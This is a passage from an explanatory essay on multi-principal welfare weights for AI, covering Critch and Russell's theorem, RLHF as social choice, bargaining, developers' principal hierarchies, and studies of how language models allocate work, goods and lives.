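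An efficient robot has to change the weights as it learns. Critch and Russell proved that it must multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, which is more than two thirds, so she gets the whole cake.

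The starting weights still matter.

| Starting weight on Alice | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 0.05 to 0.18 | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 0.18 to 0.82 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.82 to 0.95 | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 0.95 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

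Every row is efficient by Alice's and Bob's own beliefs. Their disagreement widens the range of starting weights that treat them alike, but it doesn't determine which weights to use.

It is also debatable whether the bet is an improvement. Alice's and Bob's expectations add up to 54, but no division of the cake gives them more than 40 in total. The bet is worth more than 20 to Alice only if the chance of a red cake is above two thirds, and to Bob only if it is below one third. So no single belief about the colour makes the bet better for both, and somebody who thinks the colours equally likely would expect each of them to get only 15. If the cake were two families' food for the winter, the policy would leave one family with nothing, although both had agreed to it.

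Critch and Russell defend such policies by arguing that they appeal to the principals. If countries can't agree on what a shared AI system should do, they may race to build separate ones and have less time to make them safe. A race is less likely if each side expects to benefit from the shared system. But the principals also have to keep the agreement after they learn who won, and once Bob sees that the cake is red and he has lost, he has a strong reason to switch the robot off.

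The result also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Alice might wonder what Bob knows about the cake and become less sure that it is red. If they came to hold the same beliefs, the weights would stop changing.

If the disagreement persists, one principal's weight can shrink quickly. Suppose the robot sees three red cakes before dividing a fourth. If Alice gave each cake an independent 90% chance of being red and Bob gave each a 10% chance, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. An agent that stays efficient in this sense increasingly serves the people who predict well, regardless of what the others need.

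### How human feedback sets the weights

Developers of language models usually do not write down a weight for each person. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, annotators compare two answers at a time and choose the one they prefer. The developer pools these comparisons and trains the model to produce answers like the ones the annotators chose.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies how such training affects different people. It describes each answer by a list of numerical features, which might include length and warmth. It assumes that utilities are linear, so a person's utility from an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much that person values it. A person's welfare from a model is the utility they get from it compared with picking one of the two answers at random.

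Under this assumption, one list of numbers is enough to describe how a model affects everybody. Each number is how much more of one feature the model delivers, on average, than a random choice would. The achievable lists form a convex shape with flat sides, like the utilities in the cake example, and each person's welfare is a linear function of the list. Once the developer chooses a weight for each person, finding the best model is a standard optimisation problem.

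With pooled feedback, that choice depends on which annotators are selected. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, if a model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use, it has the same average effect as a lottery. For each question, the lottery draws an annotator at random and follows that person's choice. An annotator who supplies twice as many labels is twice as likely to be drawn, and someone who supplies none has no direct influence.

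Suppose 70 annotators slightly prefer short answers, each valuing them 1 unit more than detailed ones, and another 30 strongly prefer detailed answers, each valuing them 5 units more than short ones. Every annotator supplies the same number of labels and always chooses the answer they prefer. The table shows the results of three ways of training the model, on a scale where a random choice between short and detailed answers counts as 0.

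| Method | Chance of a short answer | Welfare of each of the 70 | Welfare of each of the 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled feedback | 70% | 0.2 | −1 | −16 |
| Largest total | 0% | −0.5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Largest total if nobody may fall below −0.2 | 30% | −0.2 | 1 | 16 |

All three outcomes are efficient, because changing the share of short answers always helps one group and harms the other. Pooled feedback gives the lowest total because it reflects how many people prefer each answer but not how strongly. If the company had recruited 30 people who prefer short answers and 70 who prefer detailed ones, the model would give short answers 30% of the time, even though nobody's tastes had changed.

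Pooled feedback can lead to Pareto inefficient results when there are several kinds of question. Suppose Ada always prefers detailed answers and Ben always prefers short ones, but Ada cares five times as much about medical questions as about recipes, and Ben the reverse. If they supply equal numbers of labels, the model gives each kind of answer half the time on both topics. Both would be better off if medical answers were always detailed and recipes always short.

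Pooled feedback also has the advantage of giving consistent annotators no reason to lie. Only the direction of their preference counts, so they cannot gain by exaggerating its strength. They could if the developer instead asked people how much they cared and maximised the total. If each of the 70 people who prefer short answers claimed that short answers were worth 3 more to them instead of 1, their claims would add up to 210, compared with 150 for the other group, and the model would always give short answers.

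### A limit on harm

The last row of the table sets a floor on everybody's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that such a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. People who would be above the floor anyway get no extra weight. In the example, the floor is equivalent to raising the weight of each person who prefers short answers from 1 to about 2.1. At that weight, every mix of answers has the same weighted total, so the model can give just enough short answers to meet the floor.

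They also describe a limit on how much accommodating one person may disadvantage everybody else, which works by giving that person less weight relative to others. Someone with unusual tastes may qualify for both protection and this limit, because an ordinary model serves them badly and a model that serves them well is worse for most other people. A developer has to decide whether such a person needs protection or is asking too much.

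Wojtowicz and colleagues examined how much this matters in practice, using data in which people in five countries compared chatbot answers. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had each made at least 20 comparisons, then calculated how well each person would do under different methods. Some people did worse than they would have with random choices when the model used pooled feedback, when it maximised total welfare, and when it imitated a lottery in which every annotator had the same chance.

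A floor kept everyone's calculated welfare at or above the chosen level, but it lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it further. Most of this reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

These are calculations from estimated preferences, not measurements of people using different models. The estimates use only 15 features of an answer, and they correctly predicted about three quarters of the choices set aside for testing. Some of the apparent harm could therefore come from errors in the estimates.

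The calculations also depend on a questionable comparison between people. The statistical model estimates how strongly someone prefers an answer from how consistently they choose it. Someone who chooses one kind of answer over another 73% of the time is assigned a utility difference of 1, and someone who does so 99.3% of the time is assigned a difference of 5. Careless clicking therefore makes an annotator's preferences look weaker than they are.

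Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and floors gains power. They reply that pooled feedback already involves such a choice, because the developer chooses the annotators. Their method makes the effects of that choice easier to see and dispute. They say that who should choose is a governance question, and they do not try to answer it.

Developers also have to decide whose preferences to measure carefully. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and uses another AI model to guess the rest. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. If the developer chooses the labels that most improve average accuracy, a group can be badly represented even when the budget is large enough to represent it well.

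Ding and colleagues therefore put explicit weights on people. In one setting, they doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the population and gave priority to people whose preferences the AI model guessed badly. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained models closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive performance between using only AI guesses and using only correct labels. These experiments used synthetic preferences, so the figures might differ for real people. The developer still has to choose which group gets the extra weight.

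### Would bargaining settle the weights?

If no outsider can justify a set of weights, the principals could bargain over them. Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains over a *fallback point*, which is what each would get without an agreement.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree about the facts and bargain over the robot's policy. The policy may include lotteries.

| Without an agreement, Alice and Bob get | Policy under Nash's solution | Expected utilities |
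|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Half each | (20, 20) |
| 20 and 10 | A 25% chance of all to Alice, otherwise half each | (22.5, 15) |
| 20 and 0 | A 50% chance of all to Alice, otherwise half each | (25, 10) |

As in the loaves example, Alice does better when her own alternative is good and Bob's is bad. She could therefore gain by making Bob's alternative worse before negotiations begin.

This is a serious drawback for jointly owned AI. Critch points out that parties who fail to agree may fall back on separate, competing AI systems. A country that could build a strong system alone would then get more from an agreement than a country that could not. People with no part in the negotiations might get nothing.

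The argument for accepting this is practical. Critch notes that if a shared system is not attractive enough to each party, it will not exist, and the question of whose values it should serve will not arise. A country that expects to do well alone won't sign an agreement that leaves it worse off, however fair the weights are. This is a good reason to consider fallback points when predicting which agreements will last, but it does not show that the resulting shares are fair.

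The parties could instead start from a fallback point they consider fair, such as equal shares. But choosing that point would require a principle of distribution, and they were bargaining because they did not have one.

A floor on harm raises the same problem, because it has to be measured from some baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest a random model or the status quo, among other possibilities. Suppose that a company's existing model always gives short answers, and that the company promises to leave nobody worse off. It can then never give a detailed answer to please the 30 annotators who prefer them. If the existing model always gave detailed answers, the same promise would prevent any change in favour of the 70 who prefer short ones.

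### Developers' written priorities

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, including whom they should serve. Claude has three types of principal: Anthropic, operators (mostly companies that build products with Claude) and users (the people who talk to it).

Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, but this order is "not a strict hierarchy". Operators can restrict what Claude does for users. If an airline tells it not to discuss the weather, for example, Claude should assume there is a legitimate business reason. But users have some entitlements that operators cannot remove, and Claude may refuse even Anthropic if it asks for something unethical.

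Other people affected by a conversation are not principals. Claude should consider their interests and wellbeing but doesn't act on their behalf. If it negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

OpenAI published a new version of its own rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The new version has five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation.

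According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Care, another of the five values, includes attention to the circumstances of people the model's work affects.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has an updated "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes the earlier system, in which each instruction had a level of authority and the model was to follow the higher one when two conflicted. For example, OpenAI's safety rules took priority over a user's request for help with making a bomb. A default rule against abuse had less authority, so a user who asked the model to make fun of them would generally get what they asked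 for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

Each company's order of authority ranks instructions rather than assigning welfare weights. An instruction from a higher level can override one from a lower level regardless of how much it matters to either party. If Alice had strict priority over Bob and asked for the whole cake, the robot would give it to her, even though she would lose 10 by keeping only half and Bob would gain 20. This is efficient, and it may be sensible if Alice is responsible for the robot.

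The order also applies only where somebody has given an instruction. If the developer of a cooking app has said nothing about the length of recipes, the user can decide. The model therefore has to use its own judgement in many decisions about whom to help.

For protection, people outside the chain of command depend mainly on limits to harm and on the model's concern for them. Suppose Claude is negotiating the price of bread for Ada with Ben, who has no assistant and nowhere else to buy food. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should not deceive Ben and should consider his wellbeing, but it is still negotiating for Ada. The rules do not specify how much worse a deal for Ada it should accept so that Ben can eat.

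## How do current AI models weigh people when they allocate?

Developers' written rules let the model judge whom to help in many cases. Researchers have studied these choices by asking models to divide work, goods, money and medical care, and some report the results as weights or exchange rates between people. A model that had weights in the same sense as Alice and Bob's robot would choose efficient outcomes and make roughly the same trade-offs however the question was worded.

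### Handing out work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (October 2025), Shi, Ma and colleagues tested how 20 language models divide work among 12 recipients. The recipients were smaller language models of widely differing ability, and the tasks were mathematics problems and factual questions. Each task stood for a job opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks counted as better off. In each of the 63 cases, which had 50 tasks each, the same recipients tended to do well on every task, so giving work to the most able always conflicted with spreading it evenly.

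Fairness in this test is 1 minus the *Gini coefficient*, a standard measure of inequality. If 6 of the 12 recipients shared all the work equally, fairness would be 0.5. The other measure, which Shi and colleagues call "efficiency", is the number of tasks solved divided by a cost that rises with the length of the recipients' answers, and it has nothing to do with Pareto optimality.

| Who hands out the work | Fairness | Return | Published score |
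|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.531 | 59.38 | 29.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |

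GPT-5-High did worse than both DeepSeek models on both measures, so anyone who values fairness and return should rank it below them. Dominance doesn't rank the two DeepSeek models against each other, just as it doesn't rank two efficient splits of the loaves, because V3-0324 was fairer and V3.1 had the higher return. Of the 20 models, only the first five in the table weren't beaten on both measures by another model.

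The published score ranks the models by multiplying fairness by return. This is a value judgement, since it makes a 1% rise in fairness worth as much as a 1% rise in return. Squaring fairness to give it more weight would put Kimi-K2 first on the published averages, and ranking by return alone would put Hunyuan-TurboS first. Multiplying the averages without squaring would put Claude Sonnet 4 first, with 33.8, instead of DeepSeek-V3-0324, with 32.0. The published scores differ, perhaps because they average the products from each case.

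Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly towards "utilitarian" choices, accepting severe inequality for the sake of output. All 20 models did spread work less evenly than random choice would. But none achieved much more than half the return of a simple rule that favours the recipients with the highest returns so far.

Using the fewest-tasks rule in a random 55% of cases and the highest-returns rule in the rest would give an average fairness of about 0.64 and an average return of about 76, which beats every model on both measures. A model that maximised a weighted sum of fairness and return, with positive weights, would match or beat this mixture on at least one measure, because it could have followed the mixture itself. Part of the inequality therefore seems to come from poor allocation rather than a preference for output.

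The comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they saw only the three most recent turns of history, while the simple rules used running totals. Some models also relied too much on the initial ability ratings. The models that rank highest as chatbots tended to keep giving work to highly rated recipients whose results turned out mediocre.

The wording of the prompt also affected how the models allocated. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to one sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. When they threatened Claude Sonnet 4 with a penalty for inequality, its fairness rose by 0.23 and its return fell by about 18. That rise in fairness is larger than the gap between the fairest and the least fair of the 20 models. The average rise across the ten models that received the threat was 0.08.

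The test used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may allocate better. The recipients were programs that gain nothing from work, so the results may not apply to people who need a job to eat.

### Composing a division or picking one

Tests with goods that people value differently reveal more about what a model treats as fair. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a few people's valuations of several indivisible goods and had to find the fairest division. Hosseini and Khanna asked each question 100 times and compared the answers with those of human subjects in a 2007 study by the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe.

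One of their examples shows how fairness and efficiency can conflict. Ada values a lamp at 45, a radio at 20 and a clock at 35, while Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. They may throw things away.

| Ada gets | Ben gets | Thrown away | Value to Ada and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Radio and clock | Nothing | (45, 65) |
| Lamp and clock | Radio | Nothing | (80, 40) |
| Clock | Lamp | Radio | (35, 35) |
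| Lamp | Radio | Clock | (45, 40) |

The first two divisions are efficient. The first is best for whoever is worse off, and the second has the largest total. The third is perfectly equal if a point is worth the same to both people, but each of them would be better off with any of the other three. Only the fourth is envy-free. Ada would prefer Ben's goods in the first division, and Ben would prefer Ada's in the second. Ada and Ben can avoid envy only by wasting something, because every division that uses all three goods leaves somebody envious.

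People in the 2007 study often chose the most equal division, but the models rarely did so unless it was also envy-free. Like the human subjects, though, the models would throw away a good that nobody valued much in order to prevent envy, so they did not treat efficiency as overriding either. When the problem included money, people often used it to even out the result, but GPT-4o was the only model that did.

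An answer that fits a principle doesn't prove that the model follows that principle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave envy-free divisions in 51.1% of its answers, compared with 43.8% for people. It tended to give each person one favourite item and, if necessary, throw the rest away, which often prevents envy even if the model doesn't check for it. On problems with more goods, every model except GPT-4o often proposed divisions that met no clear standard or that people rarely chose.

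The models also answered differently when they could choose from a list. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently preferred the equal division when asked to pick the fairest of several. Difficulty may explain part of the change, because a model that composes its own answer has to find the equal division among the 729 ways to divide six goods among three people with none left over. But people who rely on a model's proposals will still get an unequal division if the model chooses the equal one only when it is on a list.

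The models' allocations also depended on the instructions. When Hosseini and Khanna did not ask for fairness, the models mostly maximised total value. When they told a model that it was one of the recipients, its answers shifted, whereas the same change had no statistically significant effect on human subjects.

*Fair Like Us?* (2026), a more recent study, had models judge divisions instead of making them. It found that models and people rank the standards of fairness in the same order, with envy-free divisions first and those that give everybody at least an equal share by their own valuation second. But most models, especially those with advanced reasoning, called envy-free divisions fair more often than people did, and accepted every weaker standard less often. These models seem stricter than people about envy, but this doesn't show how much waste they would accept to avoid it.

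### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure how much models value different people's lives. They showed a model pairs of outcomes, such as the survival of a certain number of people from one country or another, and asked which it preferred. They asked each question with the options in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome. For each group of people, they then fitted the curve

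U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives and the numbers a and b can differ between groups. Two outcomes are equivalent if they have the same utility. By this method, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference if somebody asks about it directly.

The curves produce an exchange rate between lives. If U is ln N for American lives and ln N + 2.3 for Japanese lives, one Japanese life has about the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 1 + 2.3 is 2.3 and ln 10 is about 2.3.

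A model's exchange rates between countries can be extreme even if nationality has little effect on its choices, because the rates also depend on how strongly it responds to the number of lives. If a is the same for both groups, the rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. With d = 0.23, the rate is 1.3 if a is 1, but 10 if a is 0.1. A small a means that the model barely responds to the number of lives.

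These rates also differ from welfare weights. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so each additional life in a group counts for less than the one before. A planner who adds up each person's weighted utility would count the thousandth person as much as the first.

Critics mainly objected to the wording of the prompt, which described each option as an observation about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model preferred. News that ten Americans have survived does not mean that anyone in Japan has died, so a model can prefer one piece of news without being willing to sacrifice anyone. One critic reworded the question and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had much weaker preferences between countries and between religions.

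The researchers replied that they had meant the options as pieces of news, not as a choice of whom to save. They had specified that the people would otherwise die so they could check that differences in health care between countries were not affecting the answers. They also found that the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when the model could reason before answering. This result supports the critics' view that the original figures do not describe a single set of values that GPT-4o applies everywhere.

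*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, published in late 2025 by the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium, repeated the exercise on newer models. Only Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. The method was similar, so the same objections apply, but the result makes it less likely that the unequal rates were a quirk of GPT-4o.

### Shareholders, employees and customers

Companies that use models for advice may also want to know whose interests the advice favours. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, had models rank shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Each came with a legitimate request, such as to avoid layoffs. Park compared a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and collected 400 rankings from each version.

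The raw model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. After training, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Employees gained as well. The training almost certainly caused the change, since the two versions share the same architecture and answered the same questions.

Park converts the rankings into weights by giving 5 points to the group in first place and 1 to the group in last, then dividing by the total of 15. Shareholders' average weight fell from about 0.28 to 0.20, and customers' rose from about 0.21 to 0.27. The overall imbalance between the groups hardly changed, going from 0.32 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is equal treatment and 0.40 is the same ranking every time. Park concludes that the training replaced one bias with another.

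The rankings show whom a model favours but not how much it would take from one group to benefit another, so these numbers are not welfare weights. Each place earns a fixed number of points. A model that put shareholders first would give them 5 points whether it would dismiss half the staff to raise the dividend slightly or use shareholders' interests only to break ties.

Park tested two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on a different task. In 20 dilemmas, one option protected a value such as safety, honesty or privacy, and the other served the company's interests. With neutral wording, both models chose the protective option every time. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors to each dilemma, giving 60 combinations per model. In 15 of these combinations, most of GPT-5 mini's answers switched to the company's side, while most of Claude's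 did so in one.

The two models differed most in the dilemmas about the welfare of people outside the company. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini switched in seven of nine combinations and Claude in one. Neither model switched on safety or honesty.

### What models will pay for equality

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated trade-offs more directly. They tested three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) in games with one partner and in 15 sets of simple choices. If X is the model's own money, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment, they assumed that the model's utility is proportional to

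m[(1 − s)X + sY] − q|X − Y| + rE.

Here m is the importance of money, s is the partner's share of that importance, q is how strongly the model penalizes inequality, and r is the importance of the environment. If q is positive, the model will give up some money to reduce inequality.

In the simple choices, s was about one half for all three models, so they valued a partner's gain about as much as their own. In the games, s was close to zero. Suppose contributing one token to a common fund returns 0.5 tokens to the giver and 0.8 to the partner. A model with no other concerns would contribute if s were one half, because the partner gains 0.8 tokens and the giver loses 0.5, but it would keep the token if s were zero. The gap persisted in the last round of the games, so trouble with planning ahead cannot fully explain it.

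The models' weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings. They still gave some weight to other people's payoffs. A model with s at one half, for example, would give up 5 tokens so that its partner could have 6, but it would do so just as readily if the partner were already richer.

The models were players in these games, so the results may not apply when a model divides things between other people. Self-interest in a game may also reflect how the model understands its role, since an assistant that negotiates for Ada is supposed to favour her side. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so it is unclear how much the estimates depend on the wording. The models' partners also followed rules known in advance.

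*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people in decisions made for a pair. The average weight on the partner was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for Llama 3.3 70B. The model played characters with different attitudes to risk. Its average weight was 0.00 when a risk-seeking character was paired with a neutral one, and 0.39 when a risk-averse character was paired with a neutral one. Instructions about risk should not change the weight a model puts on its partner, so either they had unintended effects or the estimated weight also reflects attitudes to risk.

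### Are the choices stable enough to be weights?

A stable ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine a weight. The robot that divided a cake between Alice and Bob gave each half for any weight on Alice between one third and two thirds. A model that always chose equal halves would be consistent, but we would still know little about how it would divide something else. To narrow the range, we need to know how large a loss to one person the model would accept for a given gain to another, and that trade-off has to stay the same from one question to the next.

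The strength of a model's preferences seems less stable than their order. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option within the list or adding a third, plainly worse option could change how strongly a model preferred an investment. When two options are nearly equal in value, a small shift can reverse the choice. The experiment concerned risk, and nobody was worse off because of a model's choice, but the same instability would make it hard to measure how much weight a model gives each person when it allocates.

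Some evidence suggests that models' preferences are more consistent. *EconEvals* (2025) measured how patient six models were about money, using 36 versions of the prompt. Differences between the models accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the results, and the version of the prompt had no significant effect. But the versions differed only in the names of the people involved, a much smaller change than the rewording that weakened GPT-4o's preferences between countries. Abels and colleagues found that estimates from one game usually helped to predict a model's choices in another. A model's behaviour in one setting can therefore help to predict its behaviour in similar settings, even though simple choices predicted the games poorly.

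Developers could avoid some of this uncertainty by telling a model which principle to follow, but models do not follow such instructions reliably. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated over scarce hospital resources. In one case, five of the eight patients needed intensive care and there were three beds. One agent received documents about an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory, and the other had either no framework or a prompt that favoured certain demographic groups. The agents with a framework did not consistently choose the allocation it recommended. Negotiation sometimes led to allocations that met standards of fairness neither agent would have met alone. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which are now old models.

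Matching exact numerical weights is harder still. When Abels and colleagues described characters who cared only about equality, the models' choices in the games implied an average q of 0.98, close to the intended 1. The models did less well with intermediate priorities. The estimated weight on money averaged 0.47 for characters meant to give it one third and 0.48 for those meant to give it one half. These averages pool characters whose other priorities differed, so individual characters may still have behaved differently.

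Further training may work better than instructions. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have a chosen tolerance for risk, and its choices closely matched the target. If the same method worked for trade-offs between people, a developer could give a model fairly exact welfare weights, but would first have to decide what those weights should be.
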